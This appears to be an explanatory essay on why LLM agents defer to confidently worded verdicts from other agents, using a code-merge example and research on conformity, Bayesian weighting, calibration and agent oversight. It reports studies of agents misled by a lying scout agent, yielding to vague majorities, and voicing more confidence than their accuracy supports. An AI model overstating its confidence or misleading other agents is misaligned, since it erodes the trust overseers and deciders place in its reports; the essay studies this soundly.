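# Why LLM agents defer to confidently worded verdicts from other agents

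## Agents that decide on other agents' reports

Many AI systems now split a task among several language models. One model does a piece of work, another reviews it, and a third decides what happens next, usually after reading only the review. The system's safety depends partly on how much of that review the deciding model accepts.

Suppose a company uses LLM agents to maintain its software. A worker agent changes the code that handles logins, and a reviewer agent reads the change and writes, "This change is certainly safe to merge." A third agent decides whether to merge changes, which means adding them to the shared code that everyone else builds on. It reads the reviewer's sentence and merges the change without looking at the code. If the change contains a flaw that lets strangers into other people's accounts, that flaw is now live. The word "certainly" may have influenced the third agent's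 decision, or the agent might have merged just as readily if the reviewer had written "probably."

*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes a team at OpenAI that built an internal product without writing any code by hand. Over five months, a handful of engineers directed Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, through roughly 1,500 pull requests (proposed changes that wait for review). The team told Codex to ask other agents for reviews, answer their comments and repeat until all of them approved. People could review a change but did not have to, and the agents often merged their own pull requests. An agent that did so was deciding on its own work, though it still acted on reviews that others had written. Lopopolo defends the light checking because agents produced changes far faster than people could read them, so correcting a mistake later took little effort, while waiting for review would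 have held up a lot of work. Lopopolo concedes that the same practice would be irresponsible where changes come slowly.

### Why the deciding agent reads a summary

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It becomes an agent when engineers connect it to tools, such as a web search or a command line, and run it in a loop. The model writes a request to use a tool, and other software carries out the request and adds the result to the model's text. The model then continues from there, and this repeats until the task ends. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". An agent can start another agent, called a subagent, to do part of a job. The agent that splits up the job and collects the results is called the orchestrator, or lead agent.

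Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes Claude's research feature, in which a lead agent makes decisions based on subagents' reports. When a user asks a question, the lead agent plans an approach and saves the plan outside its working text, because the system cuts that text off beyond 200,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). It then starts subagents, three to five at a time, and gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and boundaries. Each subagent runs its own searches, assesses the results, refines its next query and sends back its findings. The lead agent combines the findings and decides whether it needs more. Once it has enough, a separate agent matches the claims in the answer to their sources.

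Anthropic chose this design for practical reasons. When asked for all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, the system divided the companies among subagents and found the answers, while a single agent searching step by step did not. In Anthropic's own test, Claude Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents beat Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. Because the test was internal and Anthropic has since replaced those models, the result is better evidence of why Anthropic chose the design than of how much a current system would gain.

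Subagents send the lead agent short reports mainly because its context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time, is limited. Models also recall information less accurately as that text grows, an effect that Anthropic and others call context rot. A subagent may work through tens of thousands of tokens and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. If five subagents used 40,000 tokens each, their full records would total 200,000 tokens and fill the lead agent's context window, whereas their summaries would take up 10,000 at most.

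Checking subagents' work is also expensive and slow. By Anthropic's count, multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and having the lead agent reread everything would mean paying for much of that text twice. Running subagents and their tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries, but retracing each search afterwards would lose much of that saving.

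The software also limits what agents pass to each other. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, documentation for developers who build their own agents, only a subagent's final message returns to the agent that started it, not the files it opened or the commands it ran. Unless the subagent is a copy of the ongoing conversation, it starts without the parent agent's conversation, and the parent can give it only the text of the assignment.

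One of the documentation's examples is a code reviewer that can read and search files but cannot run anything; a separate subagent runs the tests. If the reviewer wrote "certainly safe to merge", it would be judging only from what it had read, but the sentence would not show this. The software would deliver the wording unchanged. Recent versions scan the final message for text that imitates system instructions and disarm or flag it, but they never reword the subagent's text.

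Short reports lose information, a process Anthropic compares to a "game of telephone." It suggests that subagents save their full output as files and give the lead agent a reference. The lead agent can then open the file, just as the agent in the merge case could open the code, but it may not.

Designers sometimes deliberately restrict what an agent sees. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, used Claude to translate Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, from one programming language to another. At least two reviewer agents examined each piece of work. Each reviewer saw the changed lines but none of the reasoning of the agent that wrote them, and was told to assume the code was wrong. One reviewer caught a change that compiled cleanly but would have freed the same memory twice. In the general recipe for such migrations that Anthropic later published, a third agent takes over when two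 reviewers disagree, which puts it in much the same position as the agent with merge rights. Besides these reviews, the translated program passed the project's entire existing test suite before the merge, but nineteen regressions (things that used to work and no longer did) still surfaced afterwards.

### The terms, applied to the merge case

The *decider* is the agent or person who reads other agents' reports and makes the choice that takes effect. In the merge case, it is the agent with the power to merge. The *reporter*, here the reviewer, is the agent that examines something and sends the decider a conclusion. That conclusion, "safe to merge", is the *verdict*. *Expressed confidence* is how much certainty the message conveys, in words ("certainly", "probably") or numbers ("95% sure").

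Some experiments separate the verdict from the confidence, which the merge sentence combines. *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses reporter agents that read a claim, mark it true or false, give a confidence between 0 and 1, and add a justification of under 100 words. A hub agent then reads the claim and the reports. The reporters' prompt includes an instruction to give a "calibrated" confidence, but their scores may still be poorly calibrated.

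*Reliability* is how often a reporter's verdicts of a given kind are right. A decider can't determine it from a single message. Someone has to collect the changes that this reviewer called certainly safe and count how many turned out to be safe. If 90 out of 100 were, the reviewer's reliability for that kind of verdict is 90%. It may be quite different for other kinds, since an agent that is good at spotting untidy code can be poor at spotting security holes.

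*Calibration* is the match between expressed confidence and reliability. When a well-calibrated reporter gives verdicts with 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. A reviewer that says "certainly" and is right nine times in ten is overconfident, given what "certainly" ordinarily means. Even a perfectly calibrated reporter can be of little help, for example if it says "60% sure" about every change and is right 60% of the time.

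*Over-deference* means giving a verdict more weight than its reliability and the cost of error justify. A reviewer who is right 90% of the time may be reliable enough to check a change to a button's colour but not nearly reliable enough to check the login code. The reliability needed in each case can be calculated. A single bad merge isn't enough to establish whether the decider over-deferred, because a sound decision to rely on an excellent reporter can still turn out badly by chance.

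Agents can also fail by trusting other agents too little, and Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested Claude models for both too much and too little trust. In the first experiment, a decider made ten to fifteen choices, such as which route to take, based on reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate. The decider received no warning, but the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. When the scout lied more often, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 0.62, while Claude Mythos 5, a more capable model, stayed near 0.85.

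The second experiment gave four agents a choice between two options. The facts they shared favoured the worse option, while facts held only by individual agents favoured the better one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 episodes and groups of other models in only 17% to 36%, although a single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly. Some of those failures may come from agents that never mentioned what they knew, and others from agents that ignored a lone dissenter. Either way, as Anthropic points out, making agents more suspicious in general would help with the lying scout but hurt here.

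### Deference, sycophancy and conformity

Researchers use *sycophancy* for a model's tendency to yield to what its user prefers or believes. In the merge case, a sycophantic decider would drop its objection because an engineer told it the change looks fine. *Conformity* means changing an answer because other agents give a different one, as when the decider has judged the change unsafe but switches because five reviewers call it safe. A decider may also defer to a report simply because it lacks information that the reporter has, even with no user to please, no majority to join and no earlier opinion to abandon. Deferring is then often sensible, which is rarely true of sycophancy.

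*Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes user-directed sycophancy, which is a response to pressure from above, from the influence that a majority of subordinates has on the agent in charge of them. According to the paper, that agent's output also replaces its subordinates' output for everyone downstream. But the paper's results show how hard it is to separate the two kinds of influence in an experiment.

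In one experiment, agents played the chairs who decide which papers a machine-learning conference accepts. An area-chair agent read a paper, four reviews and the authors' reply, then wrote a recommendation. A program-chair agent read the recommendation and the same documents, then made the final decision. In the most important condition, three vague reviews argued against the decision the conference had actually made, and one specific review argued for it. Across eight models current in 2026, the final decision matched the vague majority in 48% of 944 cases. The rate ranged from 20% for Claude Opus 5 to 71% for GLM-5.3.

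Conformity explains only part of the 48% rate of departure from the historical decision, because agents that saw the paper without any reviews also departed from it 31% of the time. The reviews can therefore account for about 17 of the 48 percentage points. The program chair agreed with the area chair's recommendation in 933 of the 944 cases. This may be almost total deference to a single report, but two agents with the same documents can also reach the same decision independently, and the rate of agreement alone is not enough to tell which happened.

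Other designs use instructions that make it hard to separate the reasons an agent defers. *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives* (2026) studies a "representative agent" that turns several peers' answers into one conclusion. The prompts tell the agent to integrate the perspectives of all the others and to choose an answer based on their responses. When the agent then picks the answer that most of its peers gave, it may be trusting them, counting their answers or following its instructions. The terminology is also mixed. For example, *Silent Dissent* (2026), which studies agents that yield to a majority, cites a paper with "multi-agent sycophancy" in its title.

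### What a confident verdict carries with it

Even with only one reporter and no user, the merge sentence contains more than a confident word. It takes a side, comes from an agent with the title of reviewer, and makes a claim that the decider cannot check without opening the code. A fuller version might also name files or cite test results. Any of these features could lead the decider to merge the change, even if the word "certainly" has no effect.

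The conference experiment offers some reason to suspect the company that the word keeps. When Xie and colleagues removed every numeric score from the reviews, the rate of following the majority fell by only 3 points. When they set two specific reviews against two vague ones, the decisions leaned towards the specific side. If that side opposed the historical decision, agents took it 51% of the time, against 31% for agents that saw only the paper. So detail moved them and scores hardly did. (The scores graded the papers, however, and not the reviewers' certainty, so this is no test of confident wording.)

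Whether the deciding agent can check a claim also seems to matter. In another part of the same study, agents wrote court rulings from case files in which one side's lawyer made a false claim that the record in the file contradicted. The false claim ended up in 2.9% of 3,832 rulings. The researchers acknowledge that some of the models may have remembered the real cases, in which case checking would explain less of the low figure than it appears to.

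The title of *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) suggests that most conformity in LLMs doesn't depend on attributing a claim to a speaker. If the same is true of verdicts, an agent deciding whether to merge code might be as likely to merge it after reading "safe to merge" in an unsigned note as after reading it in a reviewer's report.

To test whether confident wording influences deciders, an experimenter has to keep the code, reporter, verdict and reasons fixed and change only the confidence word, for example from "certainly" to "possibly". If the decider merges more often after "certainly", the wording caused the difference. Whether the decider was wrong to respond to the wording depends on the reporter. If the reporter's "certainly" verdicts are right more often than its "possibly" verdicts, the word is evidence and a good decider should use it. Otherwise, a decider that heeds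 the word will merge more bad changes along with the good ones.

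## How much weight a verdict deserves

A verdict deserves more weight the more likely it is that different facts would have produced a different verdict. Bayes' rule, the theorem for updating a probability on new evidence, makes this exact, and it is easiest to use with odds. If 70% of a worker agent's changes are safe and 30% are not, the odds that any one change is safe are 70 to 30, or 2.33. When the reviewer's verdict arrives, the decider multiplies:

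*odds after the verdict = odds before the verdict × likelihood ratio*

The *likelihood ratio* of a "safe" verdict is the share of safe changes that receive it, divided by the share of unsafe changes that receive it. If the reviewer approves 95% of safe changes and 30% of unsafe ones, the ratio is 0.95 / 0.30, or 3.17. A "safe" verdict then raises the odds that a change is safe from 2.33 to 7.39, which is an increase in probability from 70% to 88%.

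Counting gives the same result. Out of 1,000 changes, 700 are safe and 300 are not. The reviewer approves 665 of the safe ones and 90 of the unsafe ones, so 665 of its 755 approvals, or 88%, are right.

A reviewer can be right fairly often and still give verdicts that carry no information. One that approved every change would be right 70% of the time, but its likelihood ratio would be 1, so its approval would not change the decider's estimate. One reviewer's verdicts can also differ in weight. The reviewer in the example rejects 5% of safe changes and 70% of unsafe ones, a ratio of 1 to 14. Its "unsafe" verdict therefore lowers the probability that the change is safe from 70% to 14%, a much larger shift than its "safe" verdict produces in the other direction.

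### What "certainly" adds

The decider can weigh confident wording in the same way. Suppose the reviewer adds "certainly" to 80% of its "safe" verdicts that are right and to 70% of those that are wrong. The word's likelihood ratio is 0.80 / 0.70, or 1.14. It lifts the odds from 7.39 to 8.44 and the probability from 88% to 89%, about one point. If the word is missing, the probability drops to 83%. (These rates are invented, and a real model's stated confidence may be a poorer guide.)

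If a decider takes "certainly safe" to mean a 99% chance that a change is safe, it would expect about 6 of the 595 changes the reviewer describes that way to be unsafe, but 63 are. For the 99% to be justified, the reviewer would have to use "certainly" in only about 6% of its wrong approvals instead of 70%.

The 70% starting point represents everything the decider knows before it reads the report. If the decider had opened the code and found a likely flaw, it might start at 10%, and the same "safe" verdict should raise its estimate only to 26%. Bayes' rule gives the earlier estimate full weight, but models seem to give it less. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, gave models arithmetic problems along with an answer proposed by a tool or a user, and compared each model's odds on the possible answers before and after it saw the proposal. On a logarithmic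 scale, a Bayesian would give its earlier odds a weight of 1. The nine models in this test gave their earlier odds weights between 0.20 and 0.65, with lower weights when the proposal came from a tool than when it came from a user.

With a weight of 0.4 on its prior, the decider that started at 10% would end at 57% instead of 26%, and might well merge a change that it had good reason to stop. Nobody has shown that the arithmetic figures apply to code review, so the 57% only illustrates how much discounting the prior can matter.

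Kawada and Kellis also cover questions with many possible answers. A report on such a question deserves more weight if a mistaken source would rarely have given that particular answer. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't gain weight this way, because a reviewer that misses a flaw can give only one wrong answer.

### When a check is worth its price

Once the decider has a probability, it still has to choose between merging now and looking at the code first. Decision theorists measure the value of information by how much it should improve the final choice, an idea that *Value of Information* (2026), a paper on when agents should put questions to their users, credits to Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). For a decider that would otherwise merge, this comes to:

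*value of checking = probability of error × chance that the check catches it × cost of the error − price of the check*

The formula assumes that the check never raises a false alarm. Suppose a bad merge costs 100, a check costs 5, and the check catches 90% of flaws. A verdict of "certainly safe" is wrong 10.6% of the time, so checking saves 9.5 on average and costs 5. A decider that took "certainly" to mean 99% would estimate the saving at 0.9 and skip the check. Checking all 595 changes would cost 2,975 and prevent about 57 bad merges, saving roughly 5,700.

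With these figures, checking breaks even at a 5.6% probability of error, so the decider should merge unchecked only if it is at least 94.4% sure. The word "certainly" is evidence, since it raises the decider's confidence from 83% to 89%, but the decider should check either way because both are below 94.4%.

The break-even probability of error falls as the stakes rise. If the worst outcome were an ugly button, a loss of 10, the same check would be worthwhile only when the probability of error exceeded 56%. If it were a flaw in the login code, a loss of 1,000, the check would be worthwhile at anything above 0.6%, far below the error rate of a reviewer that is right 90% of the time.

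### Several verdicts, or one verdict several times

Deciders often receive more than one report. If the reviewers' errors are independent, the decider can add the logarithms of their likelihood ratios to the starting log odds. In the merge case, the starting log odds are 0.85 and a "safe" verdict adds 1.15, for a total of 2.00, or a probability of 88%. A second "safe" verdict from an independent reviewer with the same error rates adds another 1.15, which raises the probability to 96%. Checking then saves only 3.7, which is too little to justify it.

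If the second reviewer only passed on the first one's verdict, its message adds no evidence and the probability stays at 88%. The benefit of a check, 10.7, is then still greater than the 5 it takes. So the right decision about opening the code can depend entirely on whether the second reviewer reached its own verdict.

Two reviewers count as independent here only if, among unsafe changes, one missing the flaw makes it no more likely that the other missed it too. The same must hold for wrong rejections of safe changes. Two copies of one model that overlook the same kinds of flaw are not independent, even if neither has seen the other's report.

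The decider needs outside information about how the reports came about. Two agreeing messages look the same whether the second is an independent finding or a copy of the first, but the right estimate differs (in the merge case, 96% if it is independent and 88% if it is a copy). *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026), named after attacks in which one party poses as many, proves that no fixed rule using only the content of reports can be right in both situations.

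Many real cases fall between full independence and plain copying. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) calculates exactly how much partly dependent reports are worth. In its test, two sources each sent three reports about a yes-or-no fact, and each report was right 65% of the time. The prompt stated how strongly errors within a source were correlated. When three reports from one source agreed, they were worth 3 independent reports if their errors were unrelated, 1.70 at a correlation of 0.3, 1.27 at 0.6, and 1 if they were copies.

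Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol came within about 0.002 of the correct weights at both intermediate levels. Claude Haiku 5.5 counted three outright copies as about 2.9 reports. Starting from 50%, three copies justify a probability of 65%, but a weight of 2.9 would raise it to 86%. At the intermediate levels, GPT-6 Luna gave three agreeing reports less weight than one report deserves. Haiku ran with its thinking mode off and Luna with no reasoning effort, while the two accurate models did reason, so the difference in accuracy may be due as much to these settings as to the models.

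The instruction "Count each source once" is therefore right only when the reports are copies. Shao and colleagues gave it to Opus and Sol in cases where the three reports had erred independently. Both models followed it almost perfectly, and their answers got worse.

Some models don't use information about a report's origin even when they have it. In *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026), researchers asked models to judge false claims about invented people based on news reports. Two locally run models accepted more of the claims as the number of reports and outlets grew from one to three, and they disregarded a note stating that all the reports were reprints of a single wire story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. The task was easier than the one most deciders face because the experimenters had already established where the reports came from.

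Even an honest, well-calibrated and independent reporter's verdict is a summary, and it may also omit the information that matters. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) describes a monitoring task in which agents had separate readings of one machine, independent of each other once its state was known. A Bayesian formula applied to the agents' reported probabilities recovered the exact answer for all 32 patterns of readings. In a task about compatibility, the same method got only 44 of 60 cases right, although two of the three models had reported exactly correct probabilities for their own parts. A model that read the underlying specifications got all 60 right. Similarly, if two code reviewers each examine half of a change and correctly find it sound, no weighting of their verdicts can reveal that the halves don't work together.

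### Discrimination and readiness to accept

Deciders can be too trusting overall, or they can trust the wrong verdicts, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these faults. If a change to a decider's instructions cuts its acceptance of right verdicts from 90% to 70% and of wrong ones from 60% to 40%, the decider has become worse at telling right verdicts from wrong ones, even though the change looks like an improvement because fewer errors get through.

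Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out faint signals, gives a measure of this called *d′* ("d-prime"). It treats each verdict as producing some amount of evidence in the decider, more on average for right verdicts than for wrong ones, and supposes that the decider accepts whenever the evidence exceeds a threshold. The measure d′ is the distance between the two averages, in units of the spread around them. With equal spreads,

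*d′ = z(share of right verdicts accepted) − z(share of wrong verdicts accepted)*

where z turns a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, with 50% at zero. Before the change, d′ is 1.28 − 0.25 = 1.03. Afterwards it is 0.52 + 0.25 = 0.78. The position of the threshold, called the criterion, is minus half the sum of the same two z values, and it moves from −0.77 to −0.14. Higher values mean more reluctance to accept. If the decider had become more reluctant without losing any discrimination, it could have cut its acceptance of wrong verdicts to 40% and still accepted 78% of right ones, not 70%.

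Applied to the reviewer's 755 approvals, this change stops 18 more bad merges and holds up 133 more good ones. It is worth making only if a bad merge does more than about 7.4 times as much harm as holding up a good one.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give a real example of two systems with nearly the same accuracy and opposite faults. On a test of when to call a tool, two small models from 2024, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64. They were about equally good at telling the cases apart, but Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples, including many where it should not have. Dong and colleagues also trained four models to act more readily without significantly changing how well they told the cases apart. The general suspicion that Anthropic warned against may likewise shift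 an agent's threshold without improving its ability to tell cases apart.

In another experiment, elaborate claims of diligence moved the threshold in an unexpected direction. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five models accept or reject restaurant recommendations, each of which was either correct or broke exactly one of the user's requirements. The models always saw customer reviews that exposed any fault. The researchers varied only the account of how an assistant had reached the recommendation, from no account to a step-by-step one in which the assistant claimed to have double-checked the requirement in question.

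The overseers caught 99% of bad recommendations without such an account and 100% with the most elaborate version, so it did not make them less vigilant. But they wrongly rejected 39% of good recommendations without it and 60% with it, so accuracy fell from 80% to 70% while d′ stayed at roughly 2.4 to 2.7. (With so few misses, d′ is only a rough guide.) The rise in wrong rejections came mainly from three open-weight models. One of these, Qwen3-Next-80B, was almost exactly as confident when it wrongly rejected a recommendation as when it rightly accepted one. Two Claude Opus models changed much less. These figures come from a version in which the reviews did not name the restaurants. Naming them cut wrong rejections sharply, though in the open-weight models wrong rejections still rose with the length of the account.

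Chen and colleagues also calculate that, across 1,000 recommendations, half of them bad, a detailed account prevented 7 misses and caused 105 extra wrong rejections. It was therefore worth showing only if a miss was at least about 15 times as harmful as a wrong rejection. These results don't rule out that an elaborate account could hide an error that the overseer has no means of seeing.

Research on people who take advice from AI usually defines appropriate reliance as accepting the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) object that this definition blames people for bad luck and fails to separate different kinds of mistakes. They instead compare the person with an ideal Bayesian who sees the same information. They look only at cases where the person's own answer differs from the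 AI's, because when the two match, we can't tell which one the person relied on.

Guo and colleagues then split the person's losses in two. They start from the best result anyone could achieve while following the AI exactly as often as the person did. The loss from relying on the AI too much or too little is the gap between that result and the ideal Bayesian's. The rest of the loss, the gap between that result and the person's own, comes from following the AI on the wrong occasions. They measure both losses in payoffs, not in percentages of advice accepted. This matters when the AI and the person are about equally good, because whom the person follows then has little effect on the payoff.

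### A test with exact answers

Researchers need unusual conditions to tell whether a model's reliance is right, not just whether it changes in the right direction. Chu and Huang (2026) created those conditions in *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* by writing 324 scenarios in which a model works with imperfect partners and makes three decisions in a row. It may delegate a job, check a partner's work, help the partner or take over. The prompt gives the probabilities and costs, so Chu and Huang could trace every branch of every scenario and calculate which choice had the lowest expected cost.

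In one scenario, a partner has a 70% chance of being in good form. It succeeds at 90% of jobs in good form and 30% in poor form, so a success has a likelihood ratio of 3 and raises the probability of good form to 87.5%. A software change then has a 40% chance of resetting the partner's form, with good and poor equally likely. This lowers the probability of good form to 72.5%, which gives the partner a 73.5% chance of completing the last job. Failure on that job costs 12, so delegating has an expected cost of 3.18, and the model should delegate rather than buy a guaranteed backup for 3.50. If the partner had failed earlier, the expected cost of delegating would be 5.88, and the model should buy the backup.

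GPT-5.6 Sol made the best choice at all three stages in 314 of the 324 scenarios, or 96.9%. The other six models did so in 57% to 82%. In 74 of the scenarios, the first decision was whether to pay to test a partner. The test was worth the money in 42 of these and a waste of money in the other 32.

| Model | All three choices optimal | Needless tests bought (of 32) | Useful tests skipped (of 42) |
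|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 81.5% | 26 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 77.8% | 5 | 2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.7% | 13 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 62.3% | 29 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.3% | 21 | 8 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 56.5% | 14 | 5 |

The seven models bought 108 tests that weren't worth their price, in 48% of the cases where testing wasn't worthwhile, and skipped 21 that were, in 7% of the cases where it was. (DeepSeek and Qwen also lost points because some of their answers were unreadable, which ended the scenario.) Of the 108 needless tests, 61 could not have reduced later costs at all, though the result might have changed the model's estimate of the partner. Others could have reduced later costs, but by less than the price of the test. In one scenario, six of the seven models paid 0.30 for a test that saved 0.046 on average.

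Adjusting a choice in the right direction was easier than making the best choice. Chu and Huang wrote 36 pairs of histories that differed only in what the model had learned or how the partner worked. Sonnet 5 correctly switched or kept its choice in all 36 pairs, but both of its choices were optimal in only 31. In a pair about contracts, a partner's success justified keeping the default contract, and a failure justified moving to a more expensive one with performance incentives. Sonnet and Gemini bought the incentive contract after a success and an even more protective one after a failure, so they responded to the evidence but bought too much protection in both cases.

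More checking didn't mean better learning. In 15 scenarios, the best opening move was to divide the work in a way that cost slightly more but would reveal how good a partner was. Sol chose it every time, Sonnet once and Haiku never. Yet when seven matching scenarios offered the same kind of information in the form of an explicit audit, Sonnet bought the audit every time. It may have responded to the label as much as to the value of the information. Sonnet, Haiku and several others also sometimes helped the partner who would improve most, even though helping another would have saved more.

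To test whether the models' mistakes came from getting the probabilities wrong, the researchers supplied the exact updated probabilities in 24 scenarios. Haiku corrected six decisions but made new errors in five, and Luna corrected four but made new errors in three. Qwen went from 12 fully correct scenarios to 20, but much of that gain came from giving more readable answers. So for some models, at least part of the problem is turning probabilities into choices.

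These scenarios are a cleaner test than the merge case, but also an easier one. Chu and Huang's models read that a partner in good form succeeds 90% of the time and that failure loses 12. The decider in the merge case reads "certainly safe to merge" and has to work out how often such sentences are wrong, whether the reviewer looked at the relevant file, and how much damage a break-in would do. In the typical scenario, no partner argues for its own work. The prompt also lists testing, with its price, among a handful of options, which may encourage models to choose it, whereas a merging agent has to think of opening the code. The models' habit of checking too much in these scenarios is therefore weak evidence that they would check enough when a fluent report gives them a reason not to. Each model also played each scenario only once, so some of the smaller differences between models may be chance.

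A model can also judge advice well when asked, yet fail to use that judgement when it acts. *Under the Influence* (2026) studied agents given good or bad advice during tasks and found them poor at resisting the bad advice. When the researchers asked the agents to rate the advised action first, on a scale from −1 (ruinous for the task) to 1 (ideal), harmful advice averaged −0.47 and helpful advice 0.54.

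## Why agents' reports sound more certain than they are

Real models tend to express more confidence than their accuracy supports, like the reviewer in the merge case, which put "certainly" in 70% of its wrong approvals (an illustrative figure). This overconfidence comes partly from how developers train models and partly from the form of agents' reports.

A model generates text by computing a probability for every possible next token. If the reviewer gives "safe" 70% and "unsafe" 30%, then 70% is one measure of its *internal probability* that a change is safe. Its *expressed confidence* may still be "certainly safe" or "95% sure", because the model generates those words as it does any others, and nothing forces them to match the 70%. Its *reliability* can differ from both. For example, only 60% of the changes to which it gives 70% might in fact be safe.

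An agent is calibrated in the usual sense when its expressed confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers call it *faithfully calibrated* when its expressed confidence matches its internal probability. Suppose a reviewer writes that a change is "certainly" safe whenever its internal probability is 99%. If only 80% of those changes are safe, the reviewer is faithful but overconfident. Ordinary calibration matters more directly to the deciding agent, because its decisions depend on how often the verdicts are right. Faithfulness also matters, because the internal probability may be higher for good changes than for bad ones even when the reports call them all safe.

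### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is *expected calibration error* (ECE). Researchers sort a model's verdicts into bins by stated confidence. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of verdicts that were right. They then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the verdicts:

*ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |share right − average confidence|*

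Here is the calculation for an imaginary reviewer with 200 verdicts:

| Average stated confidence | Verdicts | Right | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20 | 14 (70%) | 10 | 1.0 |
| 80% | 50 | 38 (76%) | 4 | 1.0 |
| 95% | 100 | 83 (83%) | 12 | 6.0 |
| 100% | 30 | 27 (90%) | 10 | 1.5 |

The contributions add up to 9.5 points, an ECE of 0.095. ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, so researchers also compare its average confidence with its overall accuracy. This reviewer's average confidence was 88.5% and it was right 81% of the time, so it was overconfident by 7.5 points overall. That is less than 9.5 because the reviewer was underconfident in the lowest bin, which offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere.

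*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered test of eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%. Overconfidence was greatest on hard questions, and the models were underconfident on the easiest ones.

One of the six sets varied the difficulty while keeping the task the same. A model guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current minimum age, then stated the probability that the guess was within a given number of years. American life tables supplied the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. The five reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, had an average calibration error (ECE) of 0.037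 on this task, compared with 0.150 for the six others. Their guesses were barely better, so most of the difference came from judging their chances more accurately.

Another set of tests was closer to a reviewer's job. The models read an answer that someone else had supplied and stated how likely it was to be right. About half the answers were deliberately false, and on average the models overestimated how likely the answers were to be right. A reviewer with the same tendency would approve too many wrong answers.

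### Does the wording follow the internal confidence?

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, studied seven open-weight models on competition maths, science, law, multi-step puzzles and very hard expert questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored how decisive each step of a model's written reasoning sounded, from 0 to 1. The researchers compared this score with three estimates of the model's internal confidence. The first used token probabilities, and the second used hidden states, which are the network's intermediate values. For the third, they had the model continue from the same point ten times and counted how often the result agreed with the original step.

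Faithfulness here is 1 minus the gap between the decisiveness of the wording and the model's internal confidence. Scores mostly fell between 0.64 and 0.78, so the gap was typically 0.22 to 0.36.

On the expert questions, an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 got 6% right, yet its decisiveness averaged 0.68. On competition maths it got 63% right and scored 0.83. Its wording therefore grew only a little more cautious as its accuracy collapsed. But its estimated internal confidence on the expert questions was also high, between 0.65 and 0.73, so the wording was roughly in line with the model's own estimate. (These figures are averages over steps, and a model can be rightly sure of many steps on the way to a wrong answer.)

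Reasoning training produced the opposite mismatch. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary models with versions that other researchers had trained on long worked solutions. On the science questions, the decisiveness of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46 after this training, while the hidden-state estimate of its confidence rose slightly, from 0.84 to 0.89. The trained model questioned and corrected itself far more, so a decider that read all of its reasoning might trust it too little. Usually, though, the decider reads only the final message, which may contain none of this hesitation. The study scored only the reasoning, so it doesn't show how much hesitation would remain in the final message.

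Instructions to express confidence faithfully, which had helped non-reasoning models in earlier work, barely changed the average score. The three estimates of internal confidence also disagreed. Across whole pieces of reasoning, decisiveness correlated at 0.63 with the token-probability estimate but only 0.10 with the resampling estimate. How faithful a model looks therefore depends a good deal on how researchers measure its internal confidence.

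Phrases in a model's reasoning may inflate its confidence. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that all the models studied were overconfident, and identified short word sequences that contributed to this. Models were better calibrated when they were prevented from using those sequences than when they reasoned normally.

### Do models act on the confidence they state?

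A reviewer that calls a change safe has made a decision as well as a statement, since it could have replied that it couldn't tell. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested whether such decisions follow stated confidence. They let ten models answer or abstain on three sets of questions and told them what a mistake would cost. A right answer earned 1 point, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer lost a penalty that ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. With a penalty of λ, answering is worthwhile only if

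*confidence ≥ λ / (1 + λ)*

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong answer, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident, and with a penalty of 100, at least 99%. The models answered nearly every question anyway. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a collection of expert questions, GPT-5 mini's stated confidence averaged 67% under penalties of 10 or more, far below either threshold.

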